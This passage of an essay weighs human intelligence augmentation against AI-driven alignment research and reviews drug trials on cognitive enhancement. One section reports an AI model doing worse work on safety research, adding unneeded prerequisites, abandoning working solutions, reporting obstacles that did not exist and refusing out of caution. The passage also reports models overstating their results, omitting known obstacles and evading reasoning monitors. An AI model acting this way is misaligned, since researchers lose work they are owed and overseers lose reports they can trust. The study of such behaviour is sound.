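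A halt that long would also give ordinary researchers 40 more years. Augmentation would still help if the problem is too hard for them, as Benson-Tilsen believes, or if the halt turns out to be temporary. He argues that a pause is wasted unless somebody uses it to work on a lasting solution, and that having that solution a year earlier is worth as much as extending the pause by a year.

### Letting AI do the alignment research

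Leading AI companies plan instead to have AI systems do much of the alignment research. Developers would start with models that are useful but still weak enough to control, and use them to find better ways to train and check the next, more capable models. *Nobody's on the ball on AGI alignment* described something like this as probably the closest thing to a plausible plan.

In 2023, OpenAI made a large commitment to using AI for alignment research. *OpenAI launches superalignment taskforce* describes the company's promise to devote 20 percent of the computing power it had secured to the effort, with the goal of solving the alignment of superintelligence within four years. OpenAI disbanded the superalignment team in 2024, but the idea still has supporters. In *Can we safely automate alignment research*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith argues for trying extremely hard to use AI labor on the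 problem.

AI's obvious advantage is speed. AI systems already exist, a company can run thousands of copies at once, and each new model could be a better safety researcher than the last. If progress on alignment is limited mainly by thinking, as Benson-Tilsen believes, then a technology that has proved the Riemann hypothesis is a serious candidate for doing that work.

But proofs are unusually easy to check. Claude's proof is written in Lean, a language that lets a computer verify every step, so nobody has to trust the model that wrote it. No comparable program exists for checking whether a superintelligence would treat people well.

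*AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, from AI as Normal Technology, makes a similar point about AI research in general. Agents, which are AI systems that carry out long tasks by themselves, now do well on research tasks where success is easy to verify, but in much real research it is not. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave agents two unpublished research questions. The agents did all the engineering, but the researchers who had worked on the questions rejected both results.

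The research group Epoch AI ran a different test in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026). It asked models to invent a training method as good as a recent one designed by humans, which the models had not seen. After thousands of dollars' worth of experiments, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15 percent of the human method's improvement and Claude Fable 5 2 percent. Two newer models did better, but they already knew of the method.

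These scores may soon be out of date. The models' reports also overstated what they had achieved, which is a more lasting worry. Epoch AI could catch this because it had measured the improvement itself, but in alignment research there may be nothing comparable to measure.

### An AI that does worse work on safety

The plan also depends on AI systems trying as hard on safety research as they do on other work. In August 2026, OpenAI's staff noticed that GPT-6 Astra often tried less hard on safety research. It added unnecessary prerequisites to safety projects, abandoned solutions that worked and reported obstacles that did not exist. One researcher studying sabotage by AI models made no progress with Astra for days, then switched to another model and progressed quickly.

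OpenAI tested this with pairs of coding tasks and published the results in *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* (November 2026). The code in each pair did the same thing, but the names, comments and documentation made one task look like safety research and the other like research on making AI more capable. GPT-6 Astra completed about 10 percent of the hidden grading items on the safety versions and 16 percent on the capability versions, according to passages Zvi quotes in *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks*. The earlier GPT-5.6 Sol showed almost no difference.

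Ethical doubts in Astra's written reasoning may help explain the gap. According to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝 GPT-6 Astra 异常行为*, a Chinese news report on the study, the gap was still 5 percentage points after OpenAI left out the runs in which Astra openly refused. It fell to 0.75 points when OpenAI also left out every run in which Astra expressed even a brief ethical doubt. Telling Astra to be careful widened the gap by half.

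OpenAI found no evidence that Astra was strategically sabotaging safety research and considers excessive caution the simplest explanation, but it cannot rule out motives that Astra did not write down. The gap grew from almost nothing to six points during reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model gets rewards for good answers. OpenAI has not found the exact cause.

A model's excessive caution is much less alarming than hostility, but either can lead a researcher to conclude that an approach doesn't work when the model never properly tried it. Soares responded that surprises like this show that developers don't understand what is happening inside their models and should back off. Bensinger reported that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had already told reporters at Astra's launch that "progress in intelligence does not guarantee progress in alignment".

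Zvi notes that in OpenAI's tests, GPT-6.2 Astra was more likely than its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, to leave known obstacles out of its reports, and that in some tests it was better at evading the monitors that read its reasoning.

Augmented humans would face some of these difficulties too. Carlsmith points out that anyone who thinks even an AI better than the best human alignment researchers would fail needs to explain why enhanced humans would succeed. The human motives that Yudkowsky and Soares rely on are a reason to expect an augmented researcher to try hard and report honestly, but her colleagues still couldn't look up whether her solution was right.

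### Using AI to speed up the biology

AI could also help make people smarter. Yudkowsky and Soares suggest that AI systems built specifically for biotechnology might speed up the work. In 2023 Yudkowsky said that if he could write the laws, his ban on AI development would exempt systems that deal only with biology and have not been trained on internet text.

AI could save only limited time with embryo methods, because it cannot make children grow up faster. If AI cut the development time in the earlier example from eight years to two, the first augmented people would turn 20 in 2049 instead of 2055. Even a method that was ready today would not produce 20-year-olds until 2047.

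Methods for adults could gain much more from AI. If AI found a treatment that made adults far more intelligent, they could start using it as soon as doctors had tested it. Such a discovery would do more than anything else to narrow the gap between the timetables for AI and human enhancement, and a drug would be the easiest form of treatment to distribute.

Yudkowsky and Soares don't think making humans smarter would remove the need to halt AI development. They argue that even people much smarter than Einstein probably couldn't design a safe superintelligence quickly during an arms race. They also worry that AI researchers might be able to use a partial understanding of how the brain represents thoughts long before biologists could turn it into a treatment.

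## The case that smarter people would add to the danger

Even if governments halted AI development for long enough that augmentation no longer had to win a race, it could still do harm, because smarter people might make the world's ability to build AI grow faster than its ability to control it. The fullest statement of this worry is in *HIA and X-risk part 2* (January 2026), where Benson-Tilsen, a supporter of augmentation, listed every reason he could think of why his own programme might increase the risk from AI.

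He assumes that AI more capable than humans will kill everyone unless someone has solved alignment first, so anything that brings such AI closer is bad. He also assumes that anyone who wants augmentation can have it. He thinks limiting it to good people would be largely unworkable and ethically problematic, and that a programme meets a stricter test if it lowers the risk even when open to everyone.

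### What extra intelligence speeds up

Smarter workers speed up only the parts of a job that depend on thinking. Benson-Tilsen alludes to Amdahl's law, which computer engineers use to calculate the overall speedup. If a share *p* of a job depends on thinking, and augmentation makes that share *s* times as fast, the whole job goes 1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*) times as fast. The table below uses invented shares and assumes that augmentation makes thinking five times as fast.

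| Kind of work | Share that depends on thinking | Speed-up of the whole job |
|---|---|---|
| Blue-sky AI research | 90% | 3.6 times |
| Alignment research | 60% | 1.9 times |
| Large training runs | 40% | 1.5 times |
| Regulating AI | 20% | 1.2 times |

Suppose blue-sky research would produce dangerous AI in 20 years and governments need 15 years to agree on a ban, so the ban would come five years before the AI. With the speed-ups in the table, the AI would come first, in 5.6 years, and the ban would take 12.6. Benson-Tilsen calls this regulatory escape and compares it to tax evasion, where the people breaking the rules can outpace the people enforcing them.

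He expects smarter people to help little with regulation, because a lack of ideas isn't the main obstacle. Campaigners already know how to explain the danger, but doing so takes a lot of work. Politicians need time to absorb it and negotiate, and they have other things to worry about. If the method works only on embryos, the adults who have to be persuaded don't get any smarter.

Benson-Tilsen worries most about blue-sky research in the long run. It depends heavily on difficult ideas, and a theorist with an ordinary computer is hard for a regulator to find. Large training runs need data centers full of chips, which inspectors can find, and extra intelligence helps them less directly. But the companies that do this work have money and prestige, and people keep joining them despite years of public warnings. Benson-Tilsen expects many augmented children to join them too. The companies might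 also work faster for fear that augmented people would overtake them or shut them down, and a government might work faster if a rival country were augmenting its population.

### Why alignment might gain less

Benson-Tilsen thinks research that makes AI more capable can absorb new talent more easily than alignment research can. Capabilities research allows trial and error, and one good idea quickly leads to others because a new training method works with many existing designs and datasets.

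He thinks that the most important alignment problems appear only in AI that nobody has built yet, and that progress often consists of learning what will not work. He compares this, with some doubt, to P versus NP, the unsolved question of whether every problem whose answer is quick to check is also quick to solve. Mathematicians have proved that whole families of strategies cannot settle it. A newcomer who hasn't mastered those results will probably spend years on an approach already proved not to work, so adding newcomers helps less than it would in a field where they could all try different things.

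Some alignment problems do appear in existing models, though. OpenAI found by experiment that GPT-6 Astra did worse work on tasks that looked like safety research, and researchers can now test remedies the same way. One of the field's main disagreements is whether such work will carry over to a superintelligence. If it does, alignment research can make better use of additional talented people than Benson-Tilsen's list implies.

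If he is right, alignment research would benefit mostly from a few people of extraordinary ability, while AI companies could also use many people who were only somewhat cleverer. A mild drug taken by millions could then increase the danger, even if a method that produced a hundred unprecedented geniuses would reduce it.

### Who the augmented people would be

The first people to choose augmentation will do so despite reasons for caution, so they may be unusually willing to ignore such reasons in general. Benson-Tilsen suggests that they might be overconfident, selfish, or too optimistic about technology. Parents who choose it for a child might also want to enlist the child in a cause. A government that defied international pressure over augmentation would probably defy it over AI too, and one that forced augmentation on people might also force them to work on AI.

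Augmented people could also be hard to hold to account. Society has learned to persuade, supervise and punish people within roughly the present range of ability. It would be worse at noticing when a far cleverer person was lying or mistaken. Such a person might also find it harder to make friends and get suitable work, and anyone persecuted for being augmented would have less reason to care what others thought.

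Benson-Tilsen presents a version of this argument as an answer to the reversal test. He suggests that the present level of intelligence could be the best one because laws and customs have adapted to it, so a rapid change in either direction would disrupt them. Bostrom and Ord's reply that society suffers the harm of a transition only once offers little reassurance if that harm might be extinction. But this is an argument against fast change rather than greater intelligence, and it would mostly not apply to augmentation that took several generations.

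The most general item on the list is that a higher IQ makes people more capable without necessarily making them wiser. Benson-Tilsen imagines a three-year-old who suddenly gains an adult's strength. The child would do little damage if they also gained an adult's self-control, but without it the result would be a disaster. He had partly answered this concern in *HIA and X-risk part 1*, arguing that judgement and wisdom are themselves difficult mental tasks, and that spreading better values also takes brainpower.

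He says he does not believe many of the arguments on the list as he states them. Some give him "real pause", but he does not say which. Two months later, he still recommended the programme to the effective altruism movement in *New cause area*.

### Whether intelligence is what people lack

Luke Muehlhauser, who then ran MIRI, was gloomier in 2013. He doubted some forum participants' suspicion that friendly AI would need a team of people with IQs of 200. He thought people with IQs of 130 to 170 could work it out in 50 to 150 years if they worked on the right problems and did not have to race anyone. If they failed, he expected it to be for lack of rationality and philosophical skill, and he wasn't confident that either improves predictably above an IQ of about 140. He knew too many very clever people who would have welcomed an AI whose only goal was to maximise a mathematical measure of complexity.

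A 40-year halt meant to allow time for augmented researchers would be nearly long enough for ordinary researchers to succeed at the optimistic end of his estimate, but far too short at the other end. One reader objected that he should have asked how often a team that believes it has built a friendly AI would be right. A team with IQs of 150 might eventually succeed but be wrong the first time it felt sure, which is the danger Yudkowsky and Soares later stressed.

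Muehlhauser gave the most weight to the effect on overall progress. He expected a powerful method to spread widely and speed up science and economic growth, including the growth that pays for computing power and for trial and error in AI. He leaned, with regret, towards the view that slower growth would give friendly AI a better chance. Supporters could avoid the problem by secretly reserving the method for friendly AI researchers, but he thought that would be very hard unless it had some terrible drawback. If it carried a 10 percent chance of cancer, perhaps only people devoted to the cause would use it. He offered this as a quick sketch and said that colleagues, including Yudkowsky, disagreed with parts of it.

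Wei Dai, who had argued in 2011 for producing more people of von Neumann's ability, raised a similar doubt in a comment on *HIA and X-risk part 2*. He supposed that his IQ was 145 and calculated that about 11 million people were smarter, almost none of whom work on AI risk. He thought that never having considered the subject was a much weaker excuse in 2026 than it had been ten years earlier. He concluded that strategic competence, the ability to see which problems matter most and act accordingly, has surprisingly little to do with intelligence. If so, augmentation would not supply what humanity most lacks, and could easily create more and harder strategic problems.

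Another commenter pointed out that his figure assumed a world average IQ of 100. Test-makers set that average using people in the richest and healthiest countries, and the commenter put the world average nearer 90. A bell curve centered on 90 gives about 1 million people above 145. This is only a rough guide because the world's populations differ greatly, so Wei Dai had AI models redo the calculation country by country. The models first estimated 7.5 million, including 6.1 million in East Asia. Assuming slightly lower averages for China reduced the East Asian figure to between 4.5 million and 5.5 million, and the world total to between 6 million and 7 million. Even this may be too high because, as the commenter warned, Chinese test results might come mainly from cities such as Shanghai and Beijing.

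The correction matters more at higher scores. The curve predicts roughly 12,500 people above 160 if the world average is 90, compared with 260,000 if it is 100.

Wei Dai's objection is nearly as strong if 6 million very intelligent people mostly ignore the danger as it is if 11 million do. But his observation shows only that high intelligence isn't enough to make people work on the problem. Suppose that 1,000 people do most of the useful work on AI risk and that half of them have IQs above 145 (both figures are invented). About one in 12,000 people above 145 would then be doing this work, compared with one in 16 million people below. People above 145 would be over a thousand times more likely to contribute, even though nearly all of them would be doing something else. Whether augmentation helps also depends on how many people above 145 make AI more capable.

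Benson-Tilsen replied that strategic competence probably needs both high intelligence and other traits that nobody has identified. He said the same of deep philosophical ability, organising large groups and understanding other people's points of view. He thinks a higher IQ still adds a lot for people who have the other traits, but that people who lack them can use intelligence to make up the difference only with great effort and good ideas to learn from. He took this as a reason to value augmentation highly and to look for ways of encouraging the other traits.

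Wei Dai has not turned against augmentation either. Another forum user described Wei Dai's preferred plan as pausing AI development and augmenting human intelligence.

### More capable people with the same morals

Philosophers had been arguing about a broader form of the problem since 2008, when Ingmar Persson and Julian Savulescu claimed that cognitive enhancement, their term for augmentation, is dangerous without moral enhancement, by which they meant making people more altruistic and just, if necessary with drugs or genetic changes. They reasoned that doing great harm is much easier than doing great good, that scientific progress lets ever smaller groups do such harm, and that among billions of people a few will want to. Smarter people would speed up that progress, they argued, while effective moral enhancement is probably a long way off.

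In this argument, the risk that somebody uses a weapon depends heavily on how many people have access to it. Suppose each of them has a one-in-100-million chance of using it in any year. If 1,000 people have access, the chance that somebody uses it that year is 0.001 percent. If 10 million have access, the chance is about 10 percent.

The philosopher John Harris disagreed with almost all of this. In *Moral Enhancement and Freedom* (2010), he pointed out that people can save lives as quickly as they take them. In 2009 a passenger tackled a man trying to blow up an airliner with 290 people on board. Vaccination wiped out smallpox, which had killed hundreds of millions. He also argued that waiting for moral enhancement would mean more deaths from diseases that smarter scientists might have cured. Harris thought education and better reasoning were the only forms of moral enhancement with a good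 record. He worried that a treatment that made wrongdoing impossible would destroy the freedom that gives good conduct its value.

Persson and Savulescu (2011) argued in *Getting Moral Enhancement Right* that killing people is easier than saving them. Most drivers could plough into a crowd on any day, but few ever get the chance to save as many lives. Eradicating smallpox took a worldwide campaign ten years, while terrorists could release the virus in major airports far more quickly. A life depends on countless conditions, and a killer has to remove only one, whereas a rescuer who supplies one still depends on all the others. Persson and Savulescu said they did not want to halt cognitive enhancement, since moral enhancement itself needs more science. But they doubted that better reasoning would be enough, because people often know what is right and fail to do it.

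Persson and Savulescu are more convincing about how easy it is to do harm. Harris's examples show that rescues can be quick, but a rescuer, unlike a murderer, has to wait for an emergency. Harris made a more important point for AI, which he borrowed from the astronomer Martin Rees, who warned that a global village will have global village idiots. Incompetent people can cause disasters too, and kinder motives do not make them competent. Persson and Savulescu list AI among the technologies that could destroy life on Earth, but the accident that Yudkowsky and Soares fear could happen without malice if the builders wrongly think they have succeeded.

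In *Cognitive and Moral Enhancement*, Gordon and Ragonese (2022) proposed offering cognitive enhancement at first only to researchers working on moral enhancement. They noted that if everyone waits for moral enhancement before enhancing cognition, moral enhancement will come later too, because those researchers will be less able. Once a safe and effective moral treatment existed, anyone else who wanted cognitive enhancement would have to take that treatment too. In 2026, a reader of *New cause area* similarly suggested giving free cognitive enhancement to people who volunteered for moral enhancement.

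The first stage resembles the researcher version of augmentation, except that the researchers have a different problem to solve. The second needs a treatment that nobody has and a definition of moral improvement that people can accept. Sparrow objected in *Better Living Through Chemistry* that calling a drug's effects "moral enhancement" presupposes a contested account of what acting morally is. He argued that, on that account, alcohol, ecstasy and marijuana can also make people more moral. Cognitive and moral enhancement may not be separable either. *On Cognitive and Moral Enhancement*, a 2014 reply to Persson and Savulescu, argues that making someone a better thinker partly requires aiming at moral goods.

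### The danger of a power grab

A small group of people much smarter than everyone else might take control, even if it began with good intentions. Benson-Tilsen worries that the first large cohort of augmented people could become a close community whose members shared blind spots and stopped correcting one another. They and others might trust their judgment too much. They would also be unusually good at persuading the public to let them build advanced AI when they shouldn't.

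Yudkowsky and Soares call it "entirely reasonable" to worry about a power grab. On the If Anyone Builds It website, they acknowledge that the ordinary difficulties of getting people to do what they were hired to do matter far more in a group whose job is to create superintelligence. They expect their three safeguards (visibly altruistic people, slow increases in intelligence and well-designed institutions) to make these difficulties manageable. They claim only that managing them would be more feasible than controlling an AI with inhuman drives, not that it would be easy.

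Choosing altruistic people would help, but ambitious people can also behave altruistically while others are watching. Suppose 2 percent of candidates would abuse great power, and selectors reject 80 percent of those while accepting everyone else. A team of 100 would still have about a one-in-three chance of including at least one person who would abuse it. Colleagues might restrain that person, since they would be just as smart, but not if the whole team came to share the same bad idea.

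Increasing intelligence slowly would let observers stop if someone began to change for the worse. This works for a treatment that adults take in steps, and works best for a drug that wears off. It does not work the same way for the methods Benson-Tilsen favors, which edit or select genes before birth, because parents choose before anyone can know whether the child will be kind. An institution could select among the children after they grew up, but those it rejected would keep their intelligence and could work for someone else. Making each generation only slightly smarter than the last would be more cautious, but would add decades to a plan that already takes too long.

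Good institutions matter for every method, and they would have to restrain people cleverer than their designers. Courts and auditors already do something like this, but the difference in ability is much smaller.

Selecting who receives intelligence enhancement also conflicts with open access. A selected group would contain fewer dangerous people but hold a great deal of power. Open access would make dangerous people smarter too, but the majority would be better able to restrain them. Yudkowsky and Soares need selection for their team of researchers. Benson-Tilsen thinks selection is mostly unworkable, so he relies on the majority to act before a few augmented people build something that nobody can undo.

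### Four points of disagreement

Four questions of fact divide those who want to make humans smarter first, those who expect AI to arrive first or to be the better route, and those who think augmentation would add to the danger. How much can any method raise general intelligence? Do people keep their goals when a method makes them smarter? Is there enough time before superintelligent AI arrives, with or without a halt? Does the added intelligence go mainly into making AI safe or into making it more powerful?

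## What drugs do to thinking in healthy people

Drugs can be tested for their effect on general intelligence faster than any other method, because a healthy adult can take a pill at noon and sit tests that afternoon. The prescription drugs healthy people are most likely to take to raise their intelligence are modafinil, methylphenidate (sold as Ritalin) and amphetamine (the active ingredient of Adderall). In a good trial, some of the pills are placebos, and neither the volunteers nor the testers know which. Many trials also use a crossover design, in which each person takes the drug on one day and the placebo on another, so researchers can compare the same person's results on each.

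### Stimulants in rested people

In *How effective are pharmaceuticals for cognitive enhancement in healthy adults?*, Roberts, Jones and colleagues (2020) combined 47 single-dose trials in healthy adults who were not short of sleep. Fourteen tested modafinil, 24 tested methylphenidate and 10 tested d-amphetamine, the more potent of amphetamine's two mirror-image forms (one trial is counted twice). The table shows the average effects in standard deviations. An asterisk marks an effect that chance alone would produce less than 5 percent of the time.

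| Ability | Modafinil | Methylphenidate | d-Amphetamine |
|---|---|---|---|
| All tests together | 0.12* | 0.21* | 0.21 |
| Recalling learned material | 0.09 | 0.43* | −0.10 |
| Sustained attention | −0.13 | 0.42* | 1.08 |
| Holding back an automatic response | 0.27 | 0.27* | 0.21 |
| Updating what is in working memory | 0.28* | 0.06 | 0.03 |
| Spatial working memory | 0.21 | −0.14 | −0.01 |
| Selective attention | −0.01 | 0.03 | 0.98 |
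| Switching between tasks | −0.02 | 0.02 | one trial only |

An effect of 0.12 means the average person on modafinil would outscore about 55 percent of people on placebo, compared with 50 percent if the drug had no effect. The average person on methylphenidate would outscore about 58 percent.

Roberts and colleagues concluded that d-amphetamine produces no improvement and that researchers could probably stop studying it as an enhancer. That conclusion is stronger than their results justify. D-amphetamine's average effect was the same as methylphenidate's, but results varied so much between trials that the true average could be anything from a slight harm (−0.06) to a moderate benefit (0.47). The large estimate for sustained attention (1.08) comes from only three trials and is compatible with no effect.

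In *Prescription Stimulants' Effects on Healthy Inhibitory Control, Working Memory, and Episodic Memory*, Ilieva, Hook and Farah (2015) pooled 48 studies of amphetamine and methylphenidate, with 1,409 participants in total. They found small gains in self-control and in memory tested within half an hour of learning, and a medium gain in memory tested between an hour and a week later. They judged the overall benefit "probably modest", partly because unfavorable results on delayed memory and working memory appeared to have gone unpublished.

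The most thorough single trial of amphetamine found no improvement on any of its 13 measures. Ilieva, Boland and Farah (2012), in *Objective and subjective cognitive enhancing effects of mixed amphetamine salts*, gave 46 adults in their twenties who had never used stimulants 20 mg of the Adderall mixture on some days and a placebo on others. The measures included word and face memory, working memory, two creativity tasks, questions from the SAT (the American college entrance exam) and a short form of Raven's matrices, a test in which people work out the missing piece of an abstract pattern. On Raven's matrices, people solved 8.1 of 12 puzzles on the drug and 8.2 on placebo. The trial had a 95 percent chance of detecting an effect of half a standard deviation on any one measure, so a gain of that size is unlikely, but the trial could easily have missed a smaller one.

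In the same trial, participants who had scored below the median before taking any pill did better on amphetamine in word recall, Raven's matrices and a task of finding hidden shapes, while those above the median tended to do slightly worse. This happened on only three of 13 measures, and the analysis did not correct for making so many comparisons. If the pattern is real, stimulants are less likely to help the most able researchers.

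Another trial, *Cognitive enhancement effects of stimulants* (Repantis, Bovy and colleagues, 2020), compared methylphenidate, modafinil and caffeine using the same tests. It divided 48 men into three groups of 16, and each group took one of the drugs on one day and a placebo on another. Men who took methylphenidate before studying a list of 72 words remembered 20.7 of them a day later, compared with 14.1 on placebo. They also felt less tired. Modafinil had no reliable effect on any measure, and none of the drugs improved logical reasoning.

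### Exams, chess and packing problems

Laboratory tests are short and mostly simple, so they might miss benefits that appear only in demanding work. Battleday and Brem (2015) reviewed the trials of modafinil in *Modafinil for cognitive neuroenhancement in healthy non-sleep-deprived subjects* and judged that it probably improves executive functions, the abilities people use to plan and control their thinking. The gains were more consistent on complex tasks than on simple ones, which gives this idea some support. Three later experiments used tasks closer to real work, and the results were mostly disappointing.

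In *Not so smart?*, Bowman, Coghill and colleagues (2023) tested people on the knapsack problem. Each item has a weight and a value, and the person has to choose the most valuable set of items that stays within a weight limit. No quick method always works, and as items are added there are soon too many combinations for anyone to check. Forty adults tried eight of these problems, twice each, on methylphenidate, d-amphetamine, modafinil and placebo, in sessions at least a week apart.

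The drugs made people work harder but did not significantly change how often they found the best answer, which was about half the time. On methylphenidate, participants spent almost as long on the easiest problems as they did on the hardest ones on placebo. On both methylphenidate and d-amphetamine, they also moved more items in and out of the knapsack. But each move added less value, and the knapsacks they submitted were worth slightly less on average. Their first full knapsack, which usually predicts how well an attempt will go, had less in common with the best one. Bowman and colleagues concluded that people on the drugs searched more but less systematically.

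They also found that people who gained more value per move than average on placebo tended to gain less than average on each of the three drugs, while weaker performers tended to move up. Part of any such pattern can be luck, because someone who has a good day on placebo will probably do worse on another day whatever she takes. But luck would only bring the best performers back towards the average, not push them below it. The finding needs repeating because it depends on estimates of individual differences among 40 people. It fits the hint from the amphetamine trial that stimulants do least for people who are already good.

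*Methylphenidate, modafinil, and caffeine for cognitive enhancement in chess* (2017) describes a trial in which 39 male players played 15-minute games against a computer program. All three drugs made players think for longer, so they lost more games by running out of time. Over all 3,059 games, no drug improved their results. When the researchers left out the 183 games lost on time, players did better on modafinil and methylphenidate than on placebo. This second comparison overstates the drugs' benefit in timed games because it leaves out losses that the drugs helped to cause. But it may describe work without a clock fairly well, and alignment research is closer to that than to a 15-minute game. Even then, the benefit seems to come from spending more time on each move, which players can do without a drug.

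In the newest trial, *Methylphenidate (Ritalin) does not improve exam performance in an experimental setting* (Sambeth, Toth and Blokland, 2025), 75 students studied four short texts for 35 minutes and answered 60 questions about them the next day. Students who took 20 mg of methylphenidate before studying averaged 39.4 out of 72 points, those who took it before the exam averaged 40.9, and those who took only placebos averaged 37.8. These differences could easily be due to chance.

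The paper's title is more definite than its evidence. Both drug groups scored slightly higher than the placebo group, but a trial with about 25 students per group would detect a true effect of 0.21 standard deviations only about one time in nine. The result is therefore as consistent with the small average effect that Roberts and colleagues calculated as it is with no effect. It does make the large improvement that many students hope for unlikely.

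### Caffeine, nicotine, donepezil and the racetams

Caffeine blocks the brain's receptors for adenosine, a chemical that builds up during waking hours and makes people sleepy. In the trial by Repantis and colleagues, men who took 200 mg, about two cups of coffee, reacted faster in a test of sustained attention but showed no other reliable gain. Caffeine also complicates trials of other drugs, because researchers often tell volunteers to skip their morning coffee, and a stimulant may then help mainly by relieving caffeine withdrawal.

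Studies of nicotine have found surprisingly consistent benefits. In 2010 Heishman and colleagues pooled 41 placebo-controlled studies of nicotine and smoking in people who were not in withdrawal, and found gains of roughly 0.2 to 0.4 standard deviations in some measures of attention, memory and fine movement. The gains were in speed and alertness on brief tasks. Nicotine is also highly addictive.

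Donepezil, a treatment for Alzheimer's disease, slows the breakdown of acetylcholine, a neurotransmitter involved in memory. In the best-known trial in healthy people, Yesavage and colleagues (2002) gave 18 pilots either donepezil or a placebo for a month. The donepezil group retained skills they had practised in a flight simulator better than the placebo group did. Eighteen people are too few to establish much, and retaining a practised skill is different from solving a new kind of problem.

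The racetams are a family of drugs that includes piracetam, for which the word "nootropic" was invented. Roberts and colleagues meant to include racetams in their analysis, but left them out because only one trial in healthy adults met their criteria. People who recommend racetams to healthy adults therefore have almost no comparable evidence to support the recommendation.

### Creatine

Creatine is a cheap and safe supplement that helps cells restore their supply of energy. The body makes some of it, meat and fish contain more, and athletes take it as a powder to build strength. It became a favorite candidate for improving thinking because of a 2003 trial in which Rae and colleagues gave it to 45 young vegetarians. They found gains of about one standard deviation in both abstract reasoning and working memory, which would be about 15 points on the IQ scale.

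Sandkühler, Kersting and colleagues (2023), in *The effects of creatine supplementation on cognitive performance*, repeated the experiment with 123 people, about half of them vegetarians. Each took 5 g of creatine a day for six weeks and a placebo for another six. The gain from creatine was equivalent to about one IQ point on Raven's matrices and about 2.5 on repeating strings of digits backwards, but neither result was statistically significant. The plausible range for Raven's matrices runs from a loss of about one point to a gain of about three, which is consistent with a small benefit or none but rules out anything like 15 points. Scores on eight other cognitive tests showed no sign of improvement, and the vegetarians gained no more than the meat-eaters.

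A later meta-analysis, *The effects of creatine supplementation on cognitive function in adults* (Xu, Bi and colleagues, 2024), seemed more encouraging. It combined 16 trials with 492 participants, some of them ill. According to *Creatine supplementation and exercise in aging*, it found a gain of 0.31 standard deviations in memory but none in overall cognitive function. In April 2026, Citherlet pointed out a statistical error in a commentary on the meta-analysis. Some trials had given the same people several memory tests, at least seven in one case, and the analysis counted each test as if it came from different people, which makes the evidence look more precise than it is.

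*Creatine and improvement in cognitive function*, European regulators' evaluation of a proposed health claim for food labels, considered nine trials in healthy people under normal conditions, none with more than 123 participants. Machado (2026) reported in *Creatine and cognitive function* that regulatory assessments had found too little evidence that creatine improves thinking in healthy people. He did not rule out a benefit, but noted that supplements raise creatine in the brain by only about 3 to 10 percent.

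### Tired people and long use

Stimulants are more clearly useful to people who have not slept. The review *Sleep deprivation* describes an experiment in which 400 mg of modafinil significantly reduced the decline in working memory after 36 hours awake. Creatine may help too. *Single-Dose Creatine Reduces Sleep Deprivation-Induced Deterioration in Cognitive Performance* (Gordji-Nejad, Matusch and colleagues, 2026) reports that one large dose (14 g for a 70 kg person) lessened the decline in test results among 29 people kept awake for 21 hours.

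These drugs partly reverse the effects of tiredness on thinking. That matters to a pilot or a surgeon working at four in the morning, but it does not raise anyone above their rested level, and a night's sleep has the same effect. *Pills or Push-Ups?* reviewed caffeine, methylphenidate and modafinil alongside sleep, exercise and computer-based training, and concluded that the drugs were no more effective than the other methods.

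Hardly any of these trials show what a drug does after months or years, which matters to anyone hoping to raise a researcher's abilities for a whole career. Roberts and colleagues used only the first day's results from trials that lasted longer, and Ilieva and colleagues left the one trial of repeated doses out of their 2015 meta-analysis because it was too different from the rest. *The Efficacy of Modafinil as a Cognitive Enhancer* (2019) likewise covers 19 trials of single doses. Daily use could have a smaller effect if the body adjusts to the drug, or a larger one if a little extra learning each day builds up.

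Many children with attention disorders take methylphenidate for years. Sambeth and colleagues note that the drug improves these children's symptoms considerably but their school achievement only modestly. This suggests that better attention does not automatically lead to better schoolwork. The evidence is weak and indirect for healthy adults, because the children differ from them in ways that affect how the drug works.

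### Feeling sharper

At the end of each day of cognitive tests, Ilieva and colleagues asked their volunteers how much the pill had affected their performance, on a scale from 1 (extreme impairment) to 100 (extreme improvement), with 50 meaning no effect. The average answer was 50 for the placebo and 55 for amphetamine, although amphetamine had not improved their test scores. The volunteers who felt most improved were no more likely than the rest to have improved.

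The illusion was small, at five points on that scale, and only just reached statistical significance. The answers varied much more after amphetamine than after placebo, so some people must have felt considerably sharper while others noticed nothing or felt worse. Some may also have recognised they had taken a stimulant and assumed it was working.

Other research, however, also suggests that these drugs can make people overrate how well they are doing. A doctor who studied British soldiers in the Second World War wrote that people who had taken amphetamine usually judged its effects more favorably than the experimenter did. In a 1964 trial, people overestimated how well they had done on a calculus test, and those on amphetamine overestimated by more. *Sleep deprivation* warns that repeated doses of modafinil during long periods without sleep may make people overconfident without preventing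 mistakes.

Yudkowsky and Soares want augmented researchers mainly because they think present ones cannot tell when they are wrong about alignment. A drug that left a researcher's reasoning unchanged but made her slightly more pleased with it would make that problem worse. She would also be a poor judge of whether the drug worked, so a project using such a drug would have to rely on blind tests instead of asking its staff.

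### Missing results and older hopes

Journals prefer positive results, which makes drugs look more effective than they are. Suppose a drug's true effect is 0.2 standard deviations and many teams test it, each with 20 people on the drug and 20 on placebo. With groups that small, a result is statistically significant only if the measured effect is at least 0.64. If journals publish only the significant results, then even without any misconduct, every published trial will exaggerate the true effect at least threefold.

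Reviews of stimulants have probably missed some results that showed no effect, which would make their average effects too large. Roberts and colleagues left out 22 published papers because they could not get the necessary numbers, and many of those papers reported no effect. A standard statistical check did not detect publication bias, but such checks often miss it. Roberts and colleagues thought the true effects might be smaller than their averages. Ilieva, Hook and Farah asked 20 researchers for unpublished data but ended up with only three data sets, one of which was their own.

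The early estimates also help explain why writers on AI risk used to be more hopeful about drugs. In 2011, Wei Dai included drugs in a list of ways of making people smarter that were worth trying. The published estimates then included Rae's full standard deviation for creatine and, according to *Pills or Push-Ups?*, an effect of 1.4 for methylphenidate from a 2010 meta-analysis. If either figure had held up, two or three such drugs might have been enough to turn a bright person into a genius. Larger analyses since then have put creatine's effect on reasoning at 0.09 and methylphenidate's largest effect on any ability at 0.43.

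Bostrom and Roache reported in 2009 that biomedical methods typically improved performance by 10 to 20 percent. This is also less impressive than it sounds, because a percentage gain on a task does not mean an equal gain in intelligence. In the word-list experiment by Repantis and colleagues, the men remembered 46 percent more words after a day on methylphenidate than on placebo, but they did not reason reliably better.

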